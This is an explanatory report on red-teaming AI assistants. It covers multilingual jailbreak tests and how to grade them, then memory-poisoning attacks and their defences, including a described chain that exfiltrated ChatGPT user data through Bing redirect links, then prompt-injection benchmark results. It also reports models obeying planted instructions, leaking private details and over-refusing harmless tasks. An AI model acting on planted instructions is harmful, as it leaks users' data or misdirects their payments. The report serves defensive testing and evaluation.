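### Refusal, harmful help or incomprehension

As with ciphers, a model may give no harmful help only because it did not understand the request, so testers need to grade comprehension separately from safety. Anyanwu and colleagues did this for six models, with two native speakers per language. They graded a sample of 2,160 replies, 120 for each model in each language.

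Llama 3.1 8B shows why the extra grade matters. Of its 120 replies in Yoruba, it refused none, about 13 were harmful and only about 10 showed that it had understood. Depending on what a tester counts, three very different conclusions are possible:

- By refusals alone, the model failed every time, since it refused 0% of requests.
- By harmful replies alone, it was safer in Yoruba than in English, with 11% harmful against 34%.
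- By comprehension, the test shows almost nothing about its judgement, because it understood only 8% of the requests.

The last reading is the most informative. About 107 replies were not harmful, but the model can have understood the request in at most 10 of those cases, so at least 97 of the apparently safe replies came from confusion. The model also failed to understand the request in at least three of the 13 harmful cases. It sometimes repeated the request word for word, and a repeated ethnic insult could count as harmful even if the model had not understood it.

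*Minionese* reports a 100% attack success rate for the same model in Yoruba, on different requests. Its filter for incoherent replies checked only their language, characters and length, so a fluent reply on the wrong subject would pass. The model may therefore have behaved in much the same way in the tests that produced the 100% and the 11%.

A tester can avoid most of this confusion by sorting replies as follows:

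| Reply | Correct grade | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Declines indirectly, without a stock phrase | Refusal | A keyword search counts it as compliance |
| Gives a warning, then usable instructions | Harmful help | A judge notices only the warning |
| Repeats the request | Incomprehension, unless it adds something | A judge counts the repeated words as harmful |
| Answers a different, harmless question | Incomprehension | A harm judge counts it as safe, a refusal counter as unsafe |
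| Is garbled or switches language halfway | Unclear, for a native speaker to read | Software discards it, or a translation tidies it up |

In multilingual tests, as with ciphers, a stock refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request. The graders in the Nigerian study seem to have treated such refusals inconsistently. They graded GPT-4o Mini as understanding 50% of the requests in English but 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. They probably counted many of its short English refusals as not understood.

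A harmless question of similar difficulty in the same language can help to settle such cases.

### Native speakers and model judges

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the EU tested how well model judges work across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which Singapore's institute led tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged the replies, and then people graded them. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the work also included over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 agent tasks.

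The Frontier Model Forum reports that the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so testers cannot assume that a judge is accurate in every major language. The Forum recommends validating the judge separately in each one. The usual correction for judge errors then needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, estimated from replies that native speakers have graded.

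Some response patterns in the exercise also made grading harder. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions. Invented or garbled text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The graders had to add a "not applicable" category for replies that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

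Native speakers make mistakes as well. Some graders in the joint exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the Nigerian study, a third person settled disagreements, which changed 341 scores. Grading replies on dangerous technical subjects requires knowing whether the instructions would work, as well as fluency. If no one person has both skills, a speaker and a subject expert can grade the reply together.

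*Minionese* translated replies into English before grading them, which is cheaper than grading them in the original language. This works best when the replies are clear. Machine translation may turn a garbled Yoruba reply into a tidy English sentence, so people should also read a sample of the original replies.

### Where the gap has narrowed

Simply translating a harmful request into another language now works much less often than it did in 2023. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models with single harmful requests, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language. Its rates were 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 83.5% of such requests in Kiswahili. The newer study used a small, filtered subset of those requests, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

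English still had the lowest rate of harmful responses for every model in that test. The differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance, but with only 47 requests, the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

Attacks spread over several turns succeeded much more often, but language did not explain the increase. The original English scripts produced harmful content in 52.7% to 83.6% of conversations, depending on the model. With machine-translated scripts, the range was 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans, 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, and 21.8% to 58.2% in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. The last two languages also produced more irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which probably explains their lower rates. The comparison also favours English attacks because the scripts came from conversations that had already worked in English.

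The joint government exercise found a moderate safety gap between English and the other languages, with every language within about 10–15% of the English result for both models. Jailbreak protection was the weakest category and intellectual property the strongest. An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, so the models' poor language skills may account for part of the gap. The main results came from only one run per language.

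In the Nigerian study, some large gaps remained in older models. Each cell gives the percentages of requests that the model refused, answered harmfully and understood, in that order.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69, 13, 98 | 55, 6, 92 | 67, 12, 98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47, 18, 50 | 1, 41, 72 | 37, 23, 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38, 16, 74 | 0, 31, 31 | 36, 31, 68 |
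| Llama 3.1 8B | 21, 34, 82 | 0, 11, 8 | 8, 46, 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34, 13, 99 | 1, 1, 8 | 27, 28, 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5, 60, 68 | 0, 25, 28 | 4, 48, 52 |

GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of weaker safeguards. It understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused almost none, and it gave more than twice as many harmful replies as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave fewer harmful replies than in English, so a model can understand a low-resource language and still be fairly safe in it. Qwen3's 1% harmful rate in Yoruba is weak evidence of safety because it understood only 8% of the requests. In Pidgin, which it understood much better, its harmful rate was 28%, about twice as high as in English.

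Training on more languages did not guarantee safety either. Aya 101 was trained on 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests and had the highest rate of harmful responses in English.

*IndicJR* tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and several Llama models, on 45,216 prompts. In the tests where models could answer freely, the prompts were harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, surrounded by typical attack phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The reported jailbreak rate in these tests was between 93% and 100%. This rate is easy to misread, because a model that did the task had not given anyone dangerous help.

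The more relevant result comes from 60 openly harmful requests, which the models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of the time. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and Llama 3.3 70B the highest, but with only 60 requests, that difference could be due to chance. None of the requests were in English, so the result doesn't show whether the models refused less often in Indic languages than in English. Each language had only five harmful requests, so a model that refused all five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45% in that language.

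None of these studies tested this autumn's leading models, which may understand low-resource languages far better. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* reports scores of 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba across four Claude models, compared with 96.6% to 99.4% in Hindi. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but they suggest that such models will no longer resist attacks just because they don't understand them. Testers should therefore not assume that a reassuring result in Yoruba from an older model applies to a newer one.

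### Claude's seven-language test

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 policy areas. On the bare API, 94.67% of its replies were harmless, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai, where the product's system prompt was used. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API mostly because of requests about illegal drugs, where it often refused the main question but then added practical details. Anthropic says it graded strictly and that many of these replies discouraged drug use.

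Anthropic gives only pooled figures for this test. If each of the seven languages had the same number of requests, one language could account for all the failures, and its harmless rate on the API would then be about 63%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled figure doesn't rule it out. Any hidden gap on claude.ai would be much smaller, because even the worst language would have a harmless rate of about 97%.

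*Section 8*, which summarizes the system card for the April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an earlier test found minimal differences between the same seven languages. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about other languages, because most of the seven have hundreds of millions of users and none belongs to the lowest tier in *Minionese*. The Fable 5.1 test also left out the extra safeguards that run in production, so it does not show how well Anthropic's classifiers work outside English.

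### Harmless requests and multilingual classifiers

Tests in each language need harmless requests, for the same reason that tests with encoded text do. Anthropic used the same seven languages and 16 policy areas to test requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. Fable 5.1 refused none on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The system prompt therefore prevented many harmful replies while adding few refusals of harmless requests, at least on average across the seven languages.

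The answer format a test requires can greatly change how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *IndicJR*, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks when it had to begin by choosing between refusing, complying and abstaining, but none when it could reply normally. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 92% to zero. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the required format caused most of these refusals. An over-refusal test should therefore use the format that customers use.

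Classifiers trained on local text can perform much better than those built mainly for English. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, trained on prompts from Southeast Asia in nine languages, stopped 48% more attacks than LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier. LionGuard 2, built for Singapore, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its developers found that adding crudely translated training data made the classifier worse.

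Another option is to translate a message into English and then classify it. In one study in the review, this worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, although the study covered toxic language rather than jailbreaks. Translation can also remove the harmful meaning, particularly when an insult or a threat depends on local knowledge. An operator who adds this step should also keep screening the original text, as with decoded ciphers.

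To compare classifiers that block harmful messages, a tester should set each one to block the same share of harmless messages in a given language, then compare how many harmful ones it catches. Otherwise the stricter classifier will look better simply because it blocks more. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, script, type of harm and attack method rather than as a single score. Each combination needs enough requests to give a reliable result, so a team with a small budget should test a few languages thoroughly and list the ones it left out.

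## Testing whether planted instructions persist in memory

A tester can judge an encoded or translated attack as soon as the reply arrives, but a planted instruction may have no effect for weeks and then change how the assistant handles one kind of task. If nothing bad happens in the next session, the assistant may have ignored the instruction, or it may have stored it but not yet received a task it applies to. The test therefore has to follow the instruction across sessions and record what happens at each step.

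### From a document to a later reply

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent writes to memory:

- Somebody tells it to remember something, and it stores what they asked for.
- Its system prompt contains a standing rule to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The conversation gets too long or ends, and the model stores a summary of it.
- The agent completes a task and saves the steps as a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

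An attacker can exploit all four. For example, a claim that appears in several documents is more likely to enter the summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Skills carry an extra risk. Some agents revise them after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as correct, so a planted step can become more firmly embedded over time.

Products also differ in which component writes memories. According to *HackedGPT*, a set of findings the security company Tenable published in November 2025, ChatGPT's model saves memories itself using a tool called bio, and the service adds them to the system prompt of later conversations. Other products use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which reads the conversation and selects what to keep. A filter applied only to the assistant's replies does not check that selection.

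The memory store may hold the original text, short facts extracted from it, or notes linked to one another. In a later session, the service may put every memory into the prompt, search for the few that most resemble the user's request, or have another model pick the relevant ones. The assistant then acts on those memories or ignores them.

### Why a filter on one message can miss the harm

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into three levels by when the harm becomes visible. At the first level, for example, one email gives a false bank account for Mira's supplier, and the assistant stores it. At the second, one email mentions that the supplier is opening another account, a later one says that the new account has lower fees, and a third gives its number. The assistant suggests paying into the attacker's account only when it retrieves all three. At the third level, the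 assistant stores what looks like an office rule, which has no effect until Mira prepares the year-end accounts.

A filter that inspects each message as it arrives has a fair chance of stopping the first attack. It can stop the second only by rejecting messages that look like ordinary business mail, and the third only by detecting that a plausible rule is false.

Dash and colleagues measured this gap with four filters built to detect prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of memory attacks that contained a command or another visible pattern, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate from 68% to 62%.

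### Four rates instead of one

A memory test should answer four questions separately:

1. Did the service write the planted item, or something with the same meaning?
2. Did a later session retrieve it?
3. Did it change what the assistant said or did?
4. Did it survive after the user corrected or deleted it?

Suppose a tester plants an instruction in 1,000 documents. The assistant stores it in 950 cases (95%), later sessions retrieve it in 475 of those (50%), and the assistant acts on it in about 333 of those (70%). The share of documents that lead to the attacker's result is:

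0.95 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.33

Reporting only the write rate would overstate the harm almost threefold. The rates can be multiplied only if each is calculated from just the cases that passed the previous stage. The fourth rate is not part of the product because it measures how well the repair works.

A high write rate still matters even if the assistant retrieves little of what it stores, because a change to the search software could make old planted memories dangerous.

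### Accounts, sessions and resets

The test needs two accounts with identical memories, one of them a control.

1. Give both accounts the same document. Only the test account's copy contains the planted instruction, which should be harmless and easy to recognise, such as a preference for an invented brand of stationery.
2. End the session and inspect both memory stores.
3. Run the same unrelated sessions in both accounts.
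4. Open new sessions and give both accounts the same tasks, some related to the planted topic and some not. Log which memories the service retrieves and what the assistant does.
5. Tell the assistant that the memory is wrong, and repeat the tasks in a new session. Then delete the memory and repeat them again.
6. Restore both accounts to their original state before the next trial.

The control shows what the assistant would have done without the planted memory. It matters more for a real brand than for an invented one, because a model might recommend a real brand anyway. The reset matters because agents write new memories as they work, so one trial can contaminate the next.

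Testers should run unrelated sessions both before and after planting the instruction. The earlier sessions fill the memory with entries that compete with the planted one, and the later sessions show how long it can lie dormant.

Deleting the original entry may not remove a planted instruction. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, traced planted instructions through five memory systems and found that agents copied them into new entries, which would remain if only the original were deleted. With the strongest attacks on a system called A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one copy.

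Complete removal works much better. When Gao and colleagues withheld every planted record from the model, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the level of attack. A deletion test should repeat the tasks, because an entry can disappear from the settings page while a copy remains. If the behaviour continues after a full reset, the instruction is probably stored elsewhere, such as in the chat history, a file or a saved skill.

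Outside testers usually can't see what a service retrieves, and sometimes can't see what it stores. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) notes that some memory systems, including those based on document search, leave no trace that the user can inspect. Testers of those systems can report only the end result.

### What follows a high write rate

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, report some of the highest write rates. They planted false claims about the user in 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 of these, the claim concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, and in the other 200 it was meant to make an agent do something, such as send files to an outside address. The table gives the write rates for three of the six models.

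| Model and what writes the memory | Claims about the user (500) | Claims meant to cause actions (200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the model itself | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5, a separate manager | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, the model itself | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6, a separate manager | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model itself | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate manager | 13.6% | 5.5% |

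The well-known figures of 99.8% and 95% therefore apply to the easier kind of claim and the more exposed kind of memory.

The researchers then tested what happened once a planted memory was in the prompt. Depending on the model, the six models did or attempted what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of runs on agent tasks related to the memory, and in 6% to 17% of runs on unrelated tasks. Each model ran 100 tasks of each kind, and the overall rate across all 1,200 runs was 45.5%.

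For five of the models, Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the stages, using one fixed attack and a separate model to select memories. These are the results for related agent tasks:

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
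| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |

Claude's 100% in the fourth column comes from only three cases, so it is weak evidence that Claude is the worst model. On unrelated agent tasks, the combined rate was at most 5% for every model, mostly because the model selecting memories left out the planted one.

The way a product retrieves memories could change that result. When the researchers used a similarity search that always returned a fixed number of memories, it retrieved the action-related ones for at least 98% of unrelated tasks. Letting a memory search return nothing is therefore an easy precaution.

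The attacker in this study is fairly realistic. They control one document and cannot see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. The researchers also imitated each provider's own prompts and memory tools, which mattered because GPT-5.5 stored fewer claims in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. However, the later sessions were simulations, and an automated search had refined the attack beforehand.

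The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live web products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted claim in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. This confirms that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. However, the researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results don't measure how often these products store planted claims in general. The checks also tested only whether the claim was stored, not whether it affected later responses.

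When models did not act on a planted memory, they usually ignored it without comment. Claude refused openly in 49 of the 134 runs where it did not act on the memory, more often than any other model. Silently ignoring the memory protects the user for the moment, but the user never learns that it is there, and a later task may activate it.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The average success rate on MPBench, a benchmark Dash and colleagues published in June 2026, is 50.46%. This is also a write rate, meaning the share of planted items that the agent wrote to memory. It is averaged over two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 3,240 cases. Each cell in the table gives the write rate, followed by the share of written items that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

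| Attack class | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
| Repetition, to get into the summary | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
| Planted step in a skill | Not applicable | 58%, 62% |
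| Average | 34%, 17% | 67%, 65% |

Multiplying the two rates within each class and weighting the classes equally gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for attacks on OpenClaw and 43% for those on HERMES. The headline figure of 50% does not show this difference. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw looks up memories only when the agent decides to search.

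MPBench simplified the attack in its email, Slack and web tasks by giving the agent the malicious text in a labelled block beside the user's request, so the agent did not have to fetch it with a tool. The label marked the text as untrusted, which may have made the attack harder than it would be in a real product.

Gao and colleagues instead measured how often planted memories changed the final answer to the attacker's version. Across 1,227 cases and ten models, this happened 62.55% of the time without a defence. Dormant attacks succeeded most often, at 77%, compared with 52% for attacks split across several records and 45% for those in a single record. These rates are high partly because each case ends with a question designed to bring up the planted memory.

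MemoryDojo is closer to ordinary use. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna reads one malicious tool result in its first session, then does a series of normal tasks, many of which have little to do with the attack. In one experiment, the tasks came from a single field, such as banking, and the memory started empty. In another, the tasks came from four fields, and the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the system wrote the instruction to memory, then the share of all later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction, and finally the share of all later tasks in which the agent acted on it.

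| Memory system | One field, empty memory | Four fields, full memory |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 90%, 21% | 98%, 38%, 5% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 33%, 8% | 100%, 5%, 2% |
| Letta | 99%, 65%, 15% | 96%, 8%, 0% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 57%, 8% | 48%, 19%, 3% |
| Memora | 98%, 86%, 20% | 97%, 44%, 5% |

Four of the five systems saved the instruction to memory nearly every time, yet agents acted on it in at most 21% of later tasks. The earlier conversations explain much of the further drop in the last column, because the systems could retrieve them instead of the planted entry. Letta retrieved the planted entry in 56% of later tasks in the mixed-field test, but in 8% when the researchers added these conversations.

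A low rate per task can still mean that many users are harmed. With a full memory, Memora's agent followed the planted instruction in only 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs. As with repeated attempts on one scenario, a report should include both figures.

The researchers also had a model refine the attacks for each memory system. In the single-field test, this raised the share of affected tasks from 21% to 44% for A-MEM and from 15% to 46% for Letta. An operator who tests only with simple planted text will therefore underestimate the risk.

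Trojan Hippo Bench shows what a well-prepared attacker can achieve. Das and colleagues planted an instruction in an email to a simulated assistant, telling it to forward the user's private details to the attacker when the user later raised a subject such as tax or health. An automated search refined each email for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested it in a separate environment. With the most vulnerable kinds of memory, the attack still succeeded after 100 harmless sessions 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini and 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the email to the attacker contained all the private details in the user's message.

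| Result | What counts as a success | Which cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory*, 99.8% | GPT-5.5 stores the claim | 500 documents |
| *Hidden in Memory*, 60–89% | The agent does or attempts the action | Related tasks, with the memory already in the prompt |
| MPBench, 50.46% | The agent stores the item | Two agents, one model |
| *MemPoison*, 62.55% | The answer matches the attacker's | Questions designed to bring up the memory |
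| MemoryDojo, 8–21% | The agent does what the attacker wants | All later tasks in one field, before refinement |
| Trojan Hippo Bench, up to 85–100% | The attacker receives all the private details | Conversations on the chosen subject, after refinement |

MPBench and MemoryDojo both report a "retrieval success rate", but in MPBench it measures how often the memory changed the agent's behaviour, while in MemoryDojo it measures only how often the memory reached the prompt.

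### A planted memory in ChatGPT

Tenable planted a memory in ChatGPT that caused every later reply to leak private information. ChatGPT used a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so a malicious page should not have been able to obtain private information through it. But SearchGPT's output went back into the main conversation, where ChatGPT treated instructions in it as genuine, and this let Tenable plant the memory.

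The researchers also needed a way to send the data out. OpenAI checked links before displaying them, but it allowed links from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can redirect to any site Bing lists. By combining several of these links, the researchers could spell out private data one letter at a time.

Tenable reported the problems to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on ChatGPT 4o and found that several of its attacks still worked on ChatGPT 5. Closing the gap in the link check would stop this leak but would not delete memories that an attacker already planted. A retest should therefore include an account that stored the instruction before the fix.

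Das and colleagues list other demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini, most of them proofs of concept that the companies soon patched. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible in real products, but not how often anyone uses them.

### Defences at the moment of writing

The simplest defence is a system prompt instruction not to save anything from a document unless the user confirms it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a plain version hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 95% of the claims about the user. An automatically refined version cut this to 1%, but when the attacker adapted to the defence, the rate rose to 15% for GPT-5.5 and from 6% to 65% for Kimi-K2.6. Combining the plain instruction with markers around the untrusted document worked better against the adapted attack for these two models, which each stored 3%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 56%.

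The two versions of the instruction seemed to have almost no effect on ordinary requests to save a memory. When users directly asked the assistant to remember something, it saved a memory in 839 of 840 trials, and the content was right in 95%. However, these requests came without a document, so the test didn't show whether the assistant would still save something useful from a file when the user wanted it to. Such a rule is most likely to interfere in that situation.

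Gao and colleagues compared a wider range of defences. Each figure is an average over the ten models, and the second column shows how often the models answered correctly with no planted memory.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | Corrupted answers, all attacks | Single record | Several records | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
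| Model judge before writing | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 94.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defences | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated single-record attacks but let through more than a quarter of the dormant ones. By contrast, preferring reliable sources at retrieval helped most when the attack was split across several records, probably because losing one piece is enough to break it. Combining defences that act at different points worked best. The perplexity filter, which rejects unpredictable text, was the only defence with a large drawback, and it gave almost no protection.

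The small drops in usefulness in this table may be misleading, because an average can hide the complete loss of a useful ability. Das and colleagues therefore measured which kinds of work each defence still allowed. Their four defences cut attack success to as little as 0–5%, but the loss of usefulness varied widely with the task.

### Confirmation and records of origin

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of where each memory came from with a confirmation step. The software marks everything from web pages, files and tools as untrusted. A separate reader that cannot use tools searches this material and gives the main agent only a reference to what it found. Somebody must approve the exact wording of the text before the agent can read it or use it in a sensitive action. The approval screen also shows the text's source and the user's original request.

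Jiang and colleagues proved that under these rules, a value reaches a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or approved it for that tool. A proof checker verified the main theorems. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and the screen is accurate, and the rules can't prevent a user from approving something harmful. An approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, even for a different purpose.

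The researchers compared this system with other defences on Trojan Hippo, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4. They measured usefulness as the harmonic mean of scores for seven abilities, which falls to zero if a defence eliminates any one of them. All rows except the last two are for memory based on document search.

| Defence | Attack success across the four models | Usefulness |
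|---|---|---|
| None | 0–80% | 54–99% |
| No untrusted tools | 0% | 0% |
| Strict policy with a security proof | 0% | 0% |
| Limit on memory length | 0–30% | 44–82% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares related memories at retrieval | 0–70% | 34–83% |
| Model that audits memories | 0–5% | 53–91% |
| *PerMIT*, approving everything | 0–10% | 86–96% |
| *PerMIT*, with the agent's own model as approver | 0% | 79–90% |

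*PerMIT* kept most of the usefulness while stopping every attack, but the comparison has weaknesses. Attack success was low even when the system approved everything, so the confirmation decisions may have contributed less than the separation between the reader and the main agent. Claude resisted every attack without any defence, so its results can't be used to rank the defences. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts for each. If so, a true success rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with seeing no successes. The researchers also did not refine the attacks against the models that gave approval, or measure how much work the system would create for human reviewers, who may start approving requests without reading them if they see too many.

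For a product like Mira's invoice assistant, it makes sense to require confirmation for memories that could affect payments, recipients or access to files. A preferred date format probably doesn't need it. To test the confirmation step, the tester should check that the screen shows the memory's full text and real source, and that the assistant cannot store a reworded version after the user says no.

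### Expiry, review and deletion

None of these benchmarks tested expiry dates for memories. MemoryDojo offers some indirect evidence, because agents using four of the five memory systems acted on planted instructions less often in later sessions. With Letta, however, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout a mixed-field test of up to 60 sessions. Letta keeps some information permanently in the prompt, so an entry planted there remains in the prompt as others accumulate.

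Giving memories an expiry date would limit the damage from planted ones that nobody notices, but it would also delete useful preferences. The limit works only if copies keep the original date. Otherwise, under a 30-day limit, an agent that uses a planted memory on day 29 and saves a note about it may keep the instruction for another 30 days. Testers can check for this by shortening the expiry period on a private copy of the system, making the agent use the memory just before it expires, and looking for newer copies afterwards.

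User review has a similar weakness. It requires the assistant to list everything it has stored, worded clearly enough for a user to recognise a false entry. A user may notice a fake brand preference but miss an office payment rule that a colleague could plausibly have written. Showing the source beside each entry would help, because Mira is more likely to question a payment rule if she can see that it came from a supplier's invoice.

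## How current commercial models fare in published red-team results

A company choosing an assistant rarely has time to run all of these tests on every candidate, so it usually starts with published results from developers and outside testers. For the leading models, many of these results cover injections and jailbreaks, fewer cover languages other than English, and very few cover leaks between customers or planted memories.

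### The competition behind the injection benchmark

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of hijacking Claude Fable 5.1 through an instruction hidden in material the model read. Among competitors' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers.

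The attacks in the benchmark come from public competitions. In one, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to Dziemian (2026), who presented the results for Gray Swan. Participants controlled only one piece of outside material, such as a file, a web page or a tool's response. To succeed, they had to make the model do something harmful without the user noticing. For example, an attack would not count if a malicious invoice made Mira's assistant forward her mail but the assistant then told her about it.

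Gray Swan built the benchmark by removing duplicates and keeping 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker's goal is always something hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or triggering an unintended payment.

| Model, September 2026 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
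|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers' success against Fable 5.1 varied widely with the kind of work it was doing, which its average doesn't show. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The 4.1% is therefore the relevant figure for a company that wants an agent to click through its accounting software.

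The scores also rest on very few successes, with only five in 7,124 runs on Fable 5.1. If the runs were independent, the true success rate within 15 attempts could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.4%. Even the top of that range is well below Opus 5's 4.8%, so Fable 5.1's lead over the other models is probably real, at least for these attacks.

### Why a tailored attack may do better

Gray Swan kept attacks that transfer from one model to another, which suits a comparison of many models. An attacker targeting one product doesn't need an attack that transfers and can tailor the attack to that product.

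Anthropic also left out any model that participants had attacked in the competitions, because models usually do worse on attacks written for them. This makes the comparison fairer, but every published score therefore measures resistance to attacks written for a different model. The stronger version of Shade, which trained on its own test scenarios, succeeded in more than half its attempts on Fable 5.1's coding set-up.

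The models were tested under different conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their ordinary blocking classifiers but without the safeguards Anthropic built against injections. It tested rivals through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. Claude's finished products may therefore do better than the models did in the benchmark, and the benchmark does not reliably show how the models compare without safeguards.

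A classifier diverted 23% of the runs credited to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. In coding scenarios, it diverted about half. This hardly affected the benchmark score, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 diverted runs and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The handover to older models mattered much more in Anthropic's test of browser agents. With the injection safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), in ten of the 110 scenarios. Older models took over in about 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts and less than 1% of the rest. The attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, which may be why they still worked on its close successor, Opus 4.8. A misuse safeguard that hands the job to a weaker model can therefore make an agent easier to hijack.

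### How the ranking changed in six months

The lead on Gray Swan's tests changed several times in 2026. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, had the best result yet. By July, Opus 5 was ahead. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark was the most robust model from outside Anthropic.

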